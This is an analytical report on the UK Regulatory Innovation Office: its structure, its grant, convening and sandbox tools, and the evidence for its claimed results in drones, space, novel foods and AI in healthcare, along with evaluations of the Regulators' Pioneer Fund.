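# The UK Regulatory Innovation Office and faster rules for emerging technology

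## What the Regulatory Innovation Office is and how it works

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) is a UK government unit that tries to shorten the time new technologies wait for regulators' approval. Ministers launched it in October 2024 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It cannot approve products or overrule the bodies that do. It has some grant money, about 25 staff, a chair who used to be science minister, and enough standing to call regulators to meetings. It focuses on priority fields that ministers choose. The first four were AI in healthcare, engineering biology (the redesign of living organisms to make foods, fuels or medicines), space, and drones and other autonomous technology. Ministers added robotics and defence technology in early 2026.

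### Regulators, ministers and the four problems

British ministers cannot simply order a regulator to approve something. Parliament sets most regulators' duties in statute. A sponsoring department usually appoints the chair and monitors the budget, but the regulator makes individual decisions. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which decides who may fly what in British airspace, works under the Department for Transport on these terms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers dangers at work and also pesticides, works under the Department for Work and Pensions. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) is a government department with no minister at its head. Regulators also differ in their funding. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gets its money from a levy on the firms it supervises, while others depend on public funds.

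A minister who wants regulators to behave differently can change the law, which is slow, or write to them about priorities. Parliament gave many regulators a general instruction in 2015 when it passed the growth duty, which requires them to have regard to economic growth. David Willetts, the office's chair, writes in *Promoting growth through regulatory reform* (2026) that the duty "does not appear to have had much impact" on many regulators. The pamphlet gives his personal view, not government policy, but it is the fullest account of the office's approach.

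In February 2023, before the office existed, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the chancellor about problems between regulators and new technology. The office was later set up to address these problems, which its first-year report, *One Year On*, groups into four categories (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025).

First, regulators need staff who understand a new technology and have time to think about it. Many lack both the expertise and the time. Building a domestic food regime after Brexit overwhelmed the Food Standards Agency (FSA), and companies with meat grown from cells had to join a queue.

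Most people in the field accept that the state should regulate the uses of a technology and not the technology itself. This principle leads to fragmentation, because one invention can have several regulators. Willetts gives the example of an engineered organism that glows, which might help doctors track cells in a diagnosis and later make a pot plant shine at night. These products fall under different rules, and the start-up may not know at the outset which it is making.

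The third problem is pacing. Firms don't know what they will have to comply with until the rules are written, but writing them too early can stop a technology from developing before anyone knows what it is good for.

Risk aversion is the most contentious of the four. Willetts faults regulators more for considering too narrow a range of risks than for timidity. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, the Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2026), he said that the CAA rightly worries about a drone hitting a helicopter. But falls from height are the largest single cause of deaths at work, and although using a drone to inspect a pylon spares someone the climb, nobody at an aviation regulator has the job of counting that benefit.

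### From manifesto to directorate

Labour's 2024 election manifesto called regulators "ill-equipped to deal with the dramatic development of new technologies" and promised an office that would combine existing functions, speed up approvals and coordinate issues that cross regulators' boundaries. After Labour won, DSIT announced the office's launch on 8 October 2024 (Heywood, 2024, *UK government launches new Regulatory Innovation Office to reduce red tape*). Peter Kyle was technology secretary, and Vallance, by then science minister, was responsible for answering the letter he had written earlier.

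The Regulatory Innovation Office includes two functions that existed before it, according to Computer Weekly's *David Willetts to chair Regulatory Innovation Office*. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund (RPF) pays regulators and local authorities to try new approaches. The Regulatory Horizons Council (RHC), an expert committee set up in 2020, advises on how to regulate technologies that are still some way off.

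The council's best-known work predates the office. In 2021 it reported that nuclear fusion is a different process from fission and inherently safer, and so should be regulated differently. Ministers took the advice and kept fusion out of nuclear regulation. However, Willetts says the Lloyd's insurance market went on treating fusion like fission, so a company could be exempt from the nuclear rules and still face nuclear terms from its insurer. A later council report on quantum technologies led to a forum where the relevant regulators coordinate their work. The office sponsors the council, but the council has its own chair, whom Willetts cannot direct.

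Willetts, a Conservative science minister from 2010 to 2014, became chair in March 2025. The position is weaker than its title suggests. Under the terms in DSIT's *Regulatory Innovation Office Chair* (2025), the chair is a "champion" and adviser who holds no budget and manages nobody. A director, who is a civil servant, assesses the chair's performance each year, and ministers sign off public letters and statements. DSIT's *Regulatory Innovation Office, Chair*, the advertisement for the post, asked for four or five days a month. The office is a directorate of the department and has no legal personality. The secretary of state directs it and is accountable to Parliament for it. Junior ministers handled its day-to-day business, and one of them, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about its effectiveness in May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulatory Innovation Office*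 (2026).

The office has a small staff for the size of its task. It had 20 people in June 2025, according to *What is the Regulatory Innovation Office?* (2025) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, which had lobbied for the office's creation. Willetts told the Lords committee in February 2026 that there were about 25, which he thought was below the official complement. The running cost is less clear. When a peer asked for it in June 2025, Vallance replied only that DSIT met it from its existing budget (Parallel Parliament, *Regulatory Innovation Office*, 2025).

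### The levers

**Grants** are the office's most tangible tool. In October 2025 it awarded about £8.9 million in the fourth round of the RPF. Its newer AI Capability Fund, which helps regulators use AI in their own work, gave out £3.6 million in its first year. By comparison, Willetts estimates that Innovate UK, which funds start-ups, spends roughly £1 billion a year. He says he is shocked at how often a firm funded by one part of the state gets stuck in another.

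The projects vary widely. The British Board of Film Classification is using an RPF grant to build an AI tool for age ratings. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, has funding to try software that turns speech into notes during inspections, and the energy regulator Ofgem is developing a tool to speed up approvals of clean energy infrastructure. In September 2025 the office also gave £800,000 to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority work together. The forum is to prototype a single digital library of their rules. Part of the work is converting documents into a form that software can read, so that a firm can eventually ask an AI system which rules apply to it. Willetts leaves open whether such an answer should count as guidance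 or as a decision.

Besides paying for staff, a grant can help reduce a regulator's legal risk. The FSA told the office that ministers' decision to prioritise and fund cell-grown foods had left it less exposed to legal challenge from other food companies that wanted to go first. The amount of funding is unclear. Willetts put the support for the FSA's scheme at £3 million in the pamphlet, where he included the separate Scottish regulator, but told the Lords a month later that it was about £1.5 million.

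**Convening** takes up much of the office's time but costs almost nothing. Staff meet with start-ups and their regulators to go through the rules line by line. Willetts told the Lords committee about one such meeting, where the argument was over what a single sentence in a schedule meant and whether the regulator could interpret it differently. Industry groups such as techUK and the Startup Coalition supply the cases, usually when several of their members have the same problem. In its first year the office dealt with more than 150 businesses and more than 40 regulators.

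That arrangement favours firms that already know whom to call, and the "front door" pilot is an attempt to widen access. The first phase covered businesses and investors in robotics and defence technology. In April, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2026) opened the second phase, a survey for any science or technology business, whether or not it worked in a priority field. Firms named their product and the regulator they were having trouble with. The survey closed on 19 June, and the office planned to publish conclusions in the autumn, according to techUK's *Regulatory Innovation Office Opens Call for Business Insights on Regulatory Barriers* (2026).

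**Steer letters** carry authority that the office lacks. In them, ministers tell a regulator which priorities and wider benefits to take into account. Vallance and the aviation minister, Mike Kane, wrote to the CAA about drones in April 2025, and three secretaries of state signed another letter to it in January 2026 (Alexander, Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *AI-driven innovation*). Willetts thinks ministers underuse these letters and often use them badly, because a letter that lists everything sets no priorities. He would like shorter lists with more explanation, such as that the health service wants defibrillators delivered by drone, and why. On its *About us* page, the Regulatory Innovation Office says it works with ministers to provide "political cover" so that regulators will take more risk. The phrase partly explains why the Lords committee asked Willetts whether steers endanger regulators'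 independence. He answered that specific decisions stay with the regulator and that nobody can steer it outside the law.

Sandboxes are supervised programmes in which firms work out with a regulator how a new product could meet the rules. Most of those the office supports are advisory, meaning that the firm gets guidance but every existing rule still applies. They include the FSA's sandbox for novel foods (foods not commonly eaten before 1997, which need authorisation before sale), a £2 million sandbox for spacecraft that approach and service other spacecraft, and one for AI medical devices run by the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical equipment. Willetts sees a drawback in this approach because, if a rule is the obstacle, a trial that obeys it cannot show what would happen without it. A rule-suspending sandbox lifts some legal requirements for participants for a limited time. The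 FCA's Digital Securities Sandbox can do this because Parliament granted the power in primary legislation. Willetts knew of no other regulator with the same freedom and wanted Parliament to extend it, and the government has since proposed this.

The office cannot make regulators' decisions for them. When Willetts gave evidence, it worked only on technology, while the Department for Business and Trade led on regulatory policy. In AI, the office aims to get hospitals and regulators to use the technology sooner. A separate body, the AI Security Institute, works on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

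### Slug pellets, noise and the Highway Act

A small case illustrates the office's method. A drone company wanted to spread slug pellets over fields from the air. It needed the CAA to allow the flight, and it understood that it then needed the HSE to clear the new way of distributing pellets. It sought the approvals in that order, so after the CAA approved the flight, it still faced a separate process before it could start work.

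Slug control is seasonal, and by Willetts's account the wait would have made the company miss the autumn planting window and lose a year's revenue. The second process would have tested whether the pellets worked, although everyone already knew they did. The office asked the HSE whether it needed to run this process. The HSE said it did not, and the company went ahead without a change to any regulation.

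Willetts gave the Lords committee a slightly different account from the one in the pamphlet. He said the office got everyone together in a room, and the HSE concluded that it had no regulatory requirement on some of the things the company had expected it to regulate. That suggests perhaps only part of an approval stage was removed, rather than the whole stage as in the pamphlet. Both accounts come from the office's chair, so the case is more useful as an illustration of how the office works than as a measure of the time it saves.

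Overlapping regulators caused most of this delay, and Willetts's general remedy for overlap is to have them assess a product at the same time instead of one after another. An untested assumption also contributed, and he finds many of these elsewhere, in what he calls custom and practice. For example, the rules on drones mention noise but leave the CAA to judge how much weight a complaint deserves. Willetts suspects that past political pressure made the regulator overly sensitive to noise. As a result, he says, complaints could threaten a trial in which drones replace loud motorcycles for carrying medical supplies across a city. Some councils also refuse to give large drone operations permanent planning permission without a national position on noise, although no one has asked for such a position on vans and mopeds. Problems like these can be addressed without changing the rules, and a meeting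 or a steer letter may be enough.

Sometimes the law itself blocks a new technology. The Highway Act 1835 forbids anyone to drive a carriage on the pavement. The courts have never ruled on whether a knee-high delivery robot is a carriage, and they might decide that it is. Milton Keynes has pavement robots anyway, because its council was bold and the town happens to have a strip of private land between its main roads and footpaths. In other towns, the legal uncertainty may deter investors. The office cannot resolve this by bringing people together. Willetts has concluded that Parliament will have to amend the Act, and the office can only make the case for doing so.

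He insists the office cannot tell in advance which sort of obstacle it will find. That is a fair defence against the criticism that it plays "whack a mole" with individual problems, but it also means a team of 25 has to investigate each one.

### A new department and a rival centre

The office was always part of a larger programme. In March 2025 the government published its Regulation Action Plan, whose headline target was to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25% before the end of the Parliament. Administrative cost means the expense of showing compliance, such as forms and reports, not the expense of meeting the standard itself. Officials estimated this cost at £22.4 billion a year, so the target is worth £5.6 billion, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025). They made this "top-down" estimate from surveys and wage data. The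 Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade led the plan, and the office was to deal with barriers to innovation and change regulators' attitudes.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary, with science added to his brief, according to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) states that the Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and telecoms and online safety moved to the culture department. Vallance stepped down as science minister and now chairs a new AI Taskforce, according to Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*.

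The Cabinet Office's list does not mention the RIO, and a progress report on the action plan from the same month still describes it as part of DSIT (UK government, 2026). The RIO is most likely now in the new business department, which took on innovation and science and already had regulatory policy, but this is an inference from where related functions went. Willetts was still chair in mid-July, when lawmakers pressed him over the office's lack of published performance measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *Lack of metrics for the UK's Regulatory Innovation Office criticized by lawmakers*). DSIT advertised the post as a two-year appointment, while the terms of reference say the first chair's term ends in February 2028. Under either, his term had not ended by December 2026, so he has probably stayed on, although the department that agreed those terms no longer exists.

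At the October Budget the chancellor, John Healey, added a second body by restoring the Better Regulation Executive, a unit from the 2000s that had shrunk into a directorate of the business department. John Kingman and Shriti Vadera had urged something very similar the same month in *Taming Leviathan* (2026), which called for a new executive at the centre of government with a chair from outside. William Sargent, who chaired the original from 2005 to 2009 and co-founded the visual effects company Framestore, will chair it until May 2028, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). The executive is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is responsible for the 25% target, towards which the government says it has secured more than £2 billion so far. In November Sargent attended Cabinet while ministers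 sought commitments from each department.

The executive is meant to cut paperwork across the whole economy, while the office is meant to remove whatever blocks a particular new technology. But both will be writing to the same regulators, and the government has not said which body takes precedence. In February Lord Teverson, a member of the Lords committee, asked Willetts whether the office should be closer to the Cabinet Office to get regulators to listen. Willetts replied that a technology role in the technology department made a lot of sense. Five months later that department no longer existed, and the role at the centre of government has since gone to Sargent.

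In *Defence takes focus in UK Budget's £400m drone commitment*, Browning (2026) reported that the government will create a drone regulation unit under the Ministry of Defence. The unit, part of the same Budget, will work across departments to reduce regulatory barriers and open clearer routes for testing uncrewed systems. This overlaps more directly with the office's work, because drones and defence technology are two of its six priority fields.

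## Results reported in drones, space, new foods and AI in healthcare

*One Year On*, the Regulatory Innovation Office's October 2025 report, gave a headline result for each of the office's four original fields. It said drones now carried blood samples between two London hospitals in 2 minutes, compared with more than 30 by van, and that projects funded by the office would halve approval times for some new foods. For space it cited a £2.7 billion market by 2031, and for healthcare it cited AI tools that the medicines regulator was still building. Of these, only the drone journey is an outcome, since the food figure is a forecast, the space figure is the size of a market, and the AI tools were unfinished. Later, the report gives its only measured gain in the speed of approvals, which the office exists to improve. The time taken to approve complex drone flights fell by more than 60%.

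### Drones and the 60% claim

Operators need individual authorisation from the CAA to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), fly it close to people or drop something from it. Until 2025, each operator wrote a bespoke safety case and CAA inspectors judged it. ARPAS-UK (2024), the drone trade association, collected complaints that the CAA didn't acknowledge applications, took too long and had inspectors who contradicted one another. ARPAS-UK also thought the CAA wasted time reviewing poor applications that operators should have fixed first.

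The replacement is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a standard method that 67 other countries use, according to the launch announcement from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The applicant scores the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the combined score determines how much evidence the CAA requires. The service opened in April 2025, and six months later the Regulatory Innovation Office reported that it had "already reduced approval times by more than 60%".

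The office did not state the old and new approval times behind the 60% figure, the number of cases, or whether the times included waiting for applicants to answer questions. SORA had been in use for only six months, so any approval the office could have counted had taken less than six months, and the slowest cases were still waiting. If the 60% is based on an average of completed approvals, it makes the new system look faster than it is.

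The CAA has since published quarterly figures, which are outcomes:

| Quarter | SORA applications | Approvals | Share issued in under 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 62 | 18 | 50% |
| April to June 2026 | 75 | 34 | 12.5% |
| July to September 2026 | 79 | 56 | 30.35% |

The first row comes from the Civil Aviation Authority's *Service standards* and the other two from a later edition, *Our service standards*. The figures can't confirm or refute the 60% cut because they give the share of approvals that took under 90 days, not the average time. If approvals used to take ten months, a 60% cut would bring them down to four, and most would still take more than 90 days. But the figures do show that approval is not yet quick, since about 39 of 56 successful applicants in the latest quarter waited 90 days or more.

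The number of approvals, however, tripled in two quarters, and some of the spring's poor score may come from the CAA clearing old cases. Still, the CAA received 216 applications over the three quarters and approved 108, so the queue grew unless many applicants withdrew or failed. *One Year On* promised that the CAA would publish the average approval time and the split between its own time and the applicant's. Neither figure is on the service page, and an outsider would need both to check the claim.

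The new route also costs more. *Has UK SORA Made Drone Safety Better* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade publication sUAS News, puts the fee for one of the lower risk levels at £3,806, compared with £2,185 for a standard application under the old system. A firm with a contract waiting may gladly pay the higher fee if it gets a faster answer.

SORA would almost certainly have arrived without the office. In mid-2024, months before the office existed, ARPAS-UK expected SORA in mid-2025. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) paid for SORA and related digital work with £15 million of its own efficiency savings. When ministers sent the CAA six drone priorities in April 2025, they noted that all the work fell within a programme the Department for Transport had already agreed to fund (Kane, 2025, *Regulatory Innovation Office and Future Safety and Innovation (FS&I) engagement*).

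The best-documented gain in speed is older still, and the office had no part in it. In April 2024 the CAA let operators of simpler drone flights, within the pilot's sight, declare online that they met the conditions. Average processing time fell from a baseline of 14 days to 30 minutes.

### Power lines, blood samples and the 2027 target

Crewed aircraft rarely fly right beside power lines or railways, so a drone that stays close to these structures is unlikely to hit one. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has a policy on "atypical air environments" that allows drones to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in such places without closing the airspace to everyone else. According to the CAA's *Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), it had authorised 11 operations and collected data on more than 450 flights in a year. One drone strayed from its planned route, but no drone left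 the airspace reserved for its flight, and no crewed aircraft entered that reserved airspace.

The 450 drone flights without an incident are the best outcome evidence in any of the four fields, but the sample is small. The true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 150 flights, at the 95% confidence level. The CAA used the data to extend its guidance in November 2025, adding material on railways and wind farms. There was also a commercial result, as the drone company Sees.ai won a £23 million National Grid contract to inspect power lines.

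It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the office. Narayan (2026), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, told Parliament that the office had "supported the CAA to develop and expand" the policy. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Growth Duty report 2025* (2025) lists the same policy as part of its joint programme with the Department for Transport. Both accounts can be true, but neither identifies anything the CAA would have done differently without the office.

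The office has a better claim to credit for the London blood-sample flights between Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals. The CAA had been helping to arrange these since 2024 and extended the trial from six months to twelve, giving particular weight to the benefit to the health service despite the risk of noise complaints and appeals. Willetts and ministers had been pressing that argument. The April 2025 letter reminded the CAA that its guidance already let it weigh complaints against benefits, and secured an option to reserve airspace for two years, where trials had been getting 90 days. It is not clear whether the letter caused the extension, but the office exists to change how regulators weigh benefits, and the CAA did weigh them differently in this case.

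The 2-minute journey gets samples to the laboratory sooner, but this is not yet evidence that patients benefit. The office has not published how many samples go by air or how much sooner doctors get results, and a sample that arrives half an hour early may wait to be tested.

The office's influence also shows in the UK Government's 2026 priorities letter to the CAA. In it, ministers ask for fast approval of drones for hazardous jobs, such as inspecting railways and power lines, to keep workers safe. Willetts had already made this point about falls from height.

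The larger goal is routine BVLOS flight by 2027. As aviation minister, Mather (2025) repeated that date in *Uncrewed Systems* and put the year's spending on the programme at over £21 million, compared with the roughly £12.5 million that the office awarded across its two grant funds in 2025. By the following April, ministers' goal for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had become to deliver the capability in stages "between now and 2027/28", a financial year that ends in March 2028. The CAA's *CAA Growth Duty report 2026* (2026) contains both dates.

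Operators reporting to the CAA's test team made 1,672 flights between October 2024 and March 2026, about three a day across the country. Since then, home deliveries by drone have begun in Darlington, in May, and the first operation with one operator controlling several drones has launched, according to the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). The report introduces the Darlington deliveries with "Since RIO engaged", which does not show that RIO's involvement caused them.

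The money figures for drones are all forecasts. *One Year On* estimated that future flight technologies could be worth up to £103 billion to the economy by 2050. The CAA estimates that commercial drones will generate cumulative revenue of between £20.3 billion and £66.2 billion over the next 25 years. The two estimates measure different things, and the width of the CAA's range suggests how uncertain such forecasts are.

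### Space: a sandbox on paper and a promise to explore

Satellite companies complained that they had to give regulators the same information for each new mission. Firms that planned to repair, refuel or remove other people's spacecraft had no clear guidance on how regulators would treat such missions.

Astroscale, ClearSpace and D-Orbit used the £2 million sandbox to work through the licensing of an imagined servicing mission with the CAA, the UK Space Agency and Ofcom. They drafted a basic version of the licensing process and listed the gaps in the law. Under ministers' goals for 2026/27, the CAA was to close the sandbox in April with draft guidance for companies. The CAA's July report lists no servicing mission licensed as a result, so the outcome so far is clearer licensing documents. *One Year On* puts the servicing market's revenue at US$18.2 billion over a decade.

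In October 2025 the office also tried to end the repeated form-filling. In *Letter from Chair of the RIO to the Chief Executive*, Willetts (2025) suggested that an operator might hold one licence and submit only the new details of each mission. The Civil Aviation Authority (2025) replied more cautiously the next day. It promised to "explore" licensing operators, or perhaps whole constellations of satellites, over six months, and to aim for a more flexible framework by early 2027.

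The CAA's goals for 2026/27 include pilots of constellation licensing and lighter checks on operators it already knows, "where the legislation allows". They don't mention a licence for operators themselves. The July 2026 growth report repeats the CAA's earlier promise word for word, including the phrase "over the next six months", although the CAA had made that promise nine months before.

Licensing times have hardly changed. The Civil Aviation Authority issued 18 orbital licences in the year to March 2026, 13 of them (72%) within six months of a complete application, according to its *Service standards*. In the year to September it issued 15, 11 of them (73%) within six months. The two periods overlap by half. The number of licences that took more than a year fell from three to one, which is welcome, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

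Much of this agenda was also under way before the office became involved. Willetts wrote in his letter that the sandbox was among the priorities of the government's 2024 Space Regulatory Review, and that the transport department's grant already covered the new commitments. In July 2025 the CAA reported that it had aligned environmental assessments across licensing regimes and cut duplication. Three months later the office announced that it would work on streamlining environmental information for launches.

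The publication of licensing times is easier to credit to the office. Willetts asked the CAA to publish them, and it agreed to start in early 2026 and did so. The figures don't reflect especially well on the reform programme, which counts in the office's favour because it asked for them.

### New foods: the strongest claim to credit

The barrier in new foods was a shortage of staff and guidance at the FSA. Novel foods need a safety assessment and then authorisation, which Willetts said took five years in total for products grown from animal cells. The agency had little experience of these products, and companies did not know what evidence it would accept.

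The office provided £3 million, of which £1.6 million came through DSIT's Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund. That split probably explains why Willetts has quoted both £3 million and about £1.5 million for what sounded like the same scheme. The FSA used the money to hire experts and set up a research programme, and it now meets companies one to one before and after they apply. It also promised to explain how to test for allergens and how to hold tastings legally. The service keeps the same safety standard and covers cell-cultivated foods and foods from precision fermentation, in which microbes make an ingredient such as a milk protein.

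The promise is to cut five years to two and a half. *One Year On* presents this under the words "2x faster approvals" and adds that businesses "are seeing the benefits of the faster approval times", but no cell-cultivated food had completed the process. The outcomes it could report were from earlier stages:

- Seven precision-fermentation businesses had moved to the next stage of authorisation within six months.
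- Applications for cell-cultivated products had nearly doubled.
- Three companies that had not planned to apply in Britain had done so.

More applications are a sign of confidence, and they also lengthen the queue that the FSA has to clear.

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) has committed to finishing its first two safety assessments of cell-cultivated products by February 2027. The July 2026 progress report does not list either as complete. A completed assessment does not give permission to sell, because novel foods also go through a parliamentary process. Willetts told the Industry and Regulators Committee that he personally finds that process "quite demanding", and extra scientists at the FSA will not shorten it. The office forecast that the first products could be on the market within three years, by October 2028. A company that applied when the research programme opened in September 2025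 would reach the two-and-a-half-year mark in March 2028, so nobody can properly test the halving before then.

Willetts did not explain why the office's money made the FSA's choice of priorities less open to legal challenge, but the reasoning is probably as follows. When a regulator moves some applicants up its queue, others wait longer. A company left waiting can seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. If the FSA had chosen to prioritise cell-grown meat by itself, a maker of another novel food could have argued that it was using shared staff to favour one industry. A ministerial priority gives the FSA a public reason for its choice, and earmarked funding lets it argue that the extra work did not delay the other company's application. This reduces the risk of losing such a case but does not remove it.

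Willetts told the Lords that the FSA would attribute the scheme's existence entirely to the office's involvement and money. This is his report of the agency's view, and the agency had reason to be polite to a funder, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The FSA was short of capacity and exposed if it reordered the queue alone, and the office helped with both problems. Without the office, the FSA would still have assessed these foods, but probably later and with less help for applicants. Part of the credit belongs to the DSIT fund, which supplied about half the money.

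### AI in healthcare: where software becomes a medical device

AI products do not fit well into rules written for more predictable equipment. A program that drafts a radiology report may word it differently each time, and may leave out a finding or invent one. The manufacturer has to show that the program is safe, but it is not obvious what evidence would show this.

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's advisory sandbox for AI in healthcare. Developers bring a real product and work with the regulator to identify where existing rules cause difficulty and how the product might meet them. The first round included AI that helps write radiology reports and AI that draws up personalised management plans for cancer patients. The Regulatory Innovation Office reports in general terms that firms understood the regulatory challenges better and adapted their approaches, but it doesn't cite any faster approvals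 or rule changes that resulted.

A second round, announced in October 2025, includes AI assistants for clinicians. Many of these began as "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Some already fall under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, depending on what the software is for. The regulations treat a tool as a device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment, because it is helping to make a clinical decision, but not if it only records what doctor and patient said. Summaries are harder to classify, because they leave out some of the consultation and a doctor may later act on what remains. A software update can therefore turn a documentation tool into a medical device, and one purpose of the second round is to establish when that happens.

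The MHRA asked its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to consider the same question as one of its first. Alastair Denniston, who chairs the commission, also sits on the Regulatory Horizons Council. The July 2026 progress report describes the commission as part of the office's earlier work with the MHRA, but attributes no recommendation or rule change to it.

The Airlock now has secure funding of £3.6 million over three years. The government also plans a separate sandbox on using AI to develop medicines faster and with fewer animal tests. The MHRA is using the office's money to pilot AI tools to help its experts assess clinical trials and licence applications. Humans still make all the decisions. The office has not reported any time saved by these pilots.

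Official claims about the office's role have grown. In October 2025 the office said it had supported "the launch of a second year" of the Airlock. By July 2026 the government described the whole sandbox as "set up with support from" the office. The earlier, more modest claim is safer, because the MHRA led the work and would very likely have continued some form of it without the office, though perhaps on a smaller budget and without a three-year commitment.

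Since April, the MHRA and NICE, the body that decides which treatments are good value for the health service, have offered joint scientific advice and parallel approvals. The government forecasts that this separate project will save three to six months. This is the clearest promise of faster access in the July 2026 report, but the government does not credit the office with it.

### Robotics and defence

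Willetts told the Lords in February 2026 that work on the two newer fields had "literally just started". Five months later, the government reported mainly conversations with more than 40 organisations and individuals in robotics and more than 100 businesses in defence technology. These conversations have not yet led to faster approvals.

The office and the HSE are preparing guidance on the safe use of robots, including inspection robots and those that work alongside people. In defence, the office wants to help companies that need approval from both civilian and military regulators. Willetts expected to begin with uncrewed submersibles, which fall under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency as well as the military. The office is also helping to gather the rules on farm robots on a single government web page, due in early 2027.

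## What evaluations, audits and economic studies show

Researchers outside government have evaluated the first three rounds of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (RPF), the grant scheme the office took over. Their reports come closest to an independent test of the office's methods, although they cover only grants awarded before the office existed.

### What the grants changed

Kantar's *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (round 1)* (2021) covers 14 projects at 12 regulators, which shared £10 million between 2018 and 2020. In one project, the MHRA created artificial patient records so that developers could test medical software without using real patient data. Kantar, a research company, collected quarterly returns from the regulators, interviewed staff and outside partners on selected projects, and surveyed businesses and other bodies at the end.

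It then used contribution analysis, a method for cases where an experiment is impractical. Evaluators list the steps that should lead from a grant to its intended result, look for evidence that each one happened, and consider what else might explain the result. This can show that a grant plausibly helped but not how much, because nobody knows what the same regulators would have done without the money.

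No new product reached the market within the fund's 18 months, but 15 products, processes or services entered trials. Twelve of the 14 projects aimed to cut the time or cost of bringing innovations to market, which is also the office's purpose. Kantar reported "positive indications of success" on this aim but did not measure actual savings. It cites 497 organisations that said better advice had saved them time or money. The count apparently comes from the regulators' own returns, since only 45 people answered the closing survey. Most of those 45 agreed that regulators' support had cut time and cost, but they had chosen to take part, and Kantar warns against generalising from them.

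Counting launches can also miss what a grant achieves. The CAA used its grant to build an innovation team, and in June 2020 that team helped arrange a trial drone flight between hospitals in Oban and on the Isle of Mull. A different programme paid for the trial, but Kantar thinks the CAA could not have responded so fast without the team.

The second round was smaller, with up to £3.7 million for 21 projects. BEIS, the business department at the time, published the *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund Second Round* in 2023. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) summarised the fund's early evaluations and found limited near-term evidence that the grants had led to new products or services, though some regulators in the third round had changed their culture.

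Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025), of the National Centre for Social Research, looked at that change more closely in *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Round 3)*. Their evidence came from 99 interviews and other qualitative exercises. They spoke to the leaders of all 24 projects, to businesses, and to some regulators that had not taken part. Those regulators could have served as a comparison group, but the evaluation did not compare them with the regulators that took part.

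The evaluation found strong evidence that the grants had made regulators more willing and able to support innovation, but few signs that this change had spread much beyond the project teams to the rest of the organisation. Regulators worked well together within projects, but there was little evidence of influence on anyone outside them. Evidence was "still emerging" on the broadest aim, a regulatory system that makes innovation easier. The summary still says the fund contributed to a more supportive regulatory environment, which is more generous than the detailed findings.

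Project leaders consistently told the evaluators that the grant had made the work possible. They were well placed to know, but they also had a reason to praise a fund they might apply to again.

The evaluation is more persuasive on practical matters. Short projects had only five weeks to set up, over Christmas, and struggled to recruit. Longer projects could take up to ten months to set up, but some lost staff and their partners' interest while they waited. This matters for the office because it mainly helps regulators that lack expertise by giving them grants to hire experts, and a regulator may spend much of a short grant period looking for the right people.

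The 16 projects in round four, the first round that the office itself awarded, were due to finish in September 2026. Kantar's report on round one came out a year after most of that round's projects ended, so a full evaluation of round four is unlikely before autumn 2027.

The AI Capability Fund should be easier to judge. A regulator can time its assessors on similar applications with and without an AI tool, then have someone check both sets of decisions for mistakes.

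### Eighteen regulators on their own expertise

Before the office existed, the Regulatory Horizons Council (RHC) asked regulators whether they could keep up with technology. The RHC's *Closing the gap* (2022) reports that nine of the 18 regulators that replied agreed that they had enough expertise in the innovations relevant to them, six disagreed and three neither agreed nor disagreed. Ten said a lack of resources kept them from engaging with more outside groups. Sixteen encouraged experiments in some way, usually through an advice service, and six ran sandboxes.

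These answers fit Patrick Vallance's diagnosis that regulators lack staff and time, but they can't show how common the problem is. The council sent the survey to 58 regulators through two networks, one of them for regulators interested in innovation, and 40 did not reply. The 18 that replied included the CAA, the HSE and the regulators of farriers and sports grounds. Neither the FSA nor the MHRA took part, so the survey has no answers from the regulators responsible for two of the office's first four fields.

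A regulator's opinion of its own expertise is also a poor guide to its speed, because a confident regulator may still have a long queue. A regulator that admits to gaps may know its weaknesses better than the others do. The Regulatory Horizons Council declined to generalise from the sample.

A National Audit Office survey about the growth duty in summer 2025 had a much better response, with 56 of the 61 regulators approached answering. Forty said they had done something differently because of the duty. Of those 40, 60% had discussed it at a board meeting, but only 13%, or about five regulators, had changed any regulatory decisions. These answers are also self-reported, but regulators had little reason to understate their response to a legal duty. The survey supports Willetts's view that the duty has had little effect, and suggests that changing what regulators discuss may not change what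 they approve.

### Regulation and economic growth

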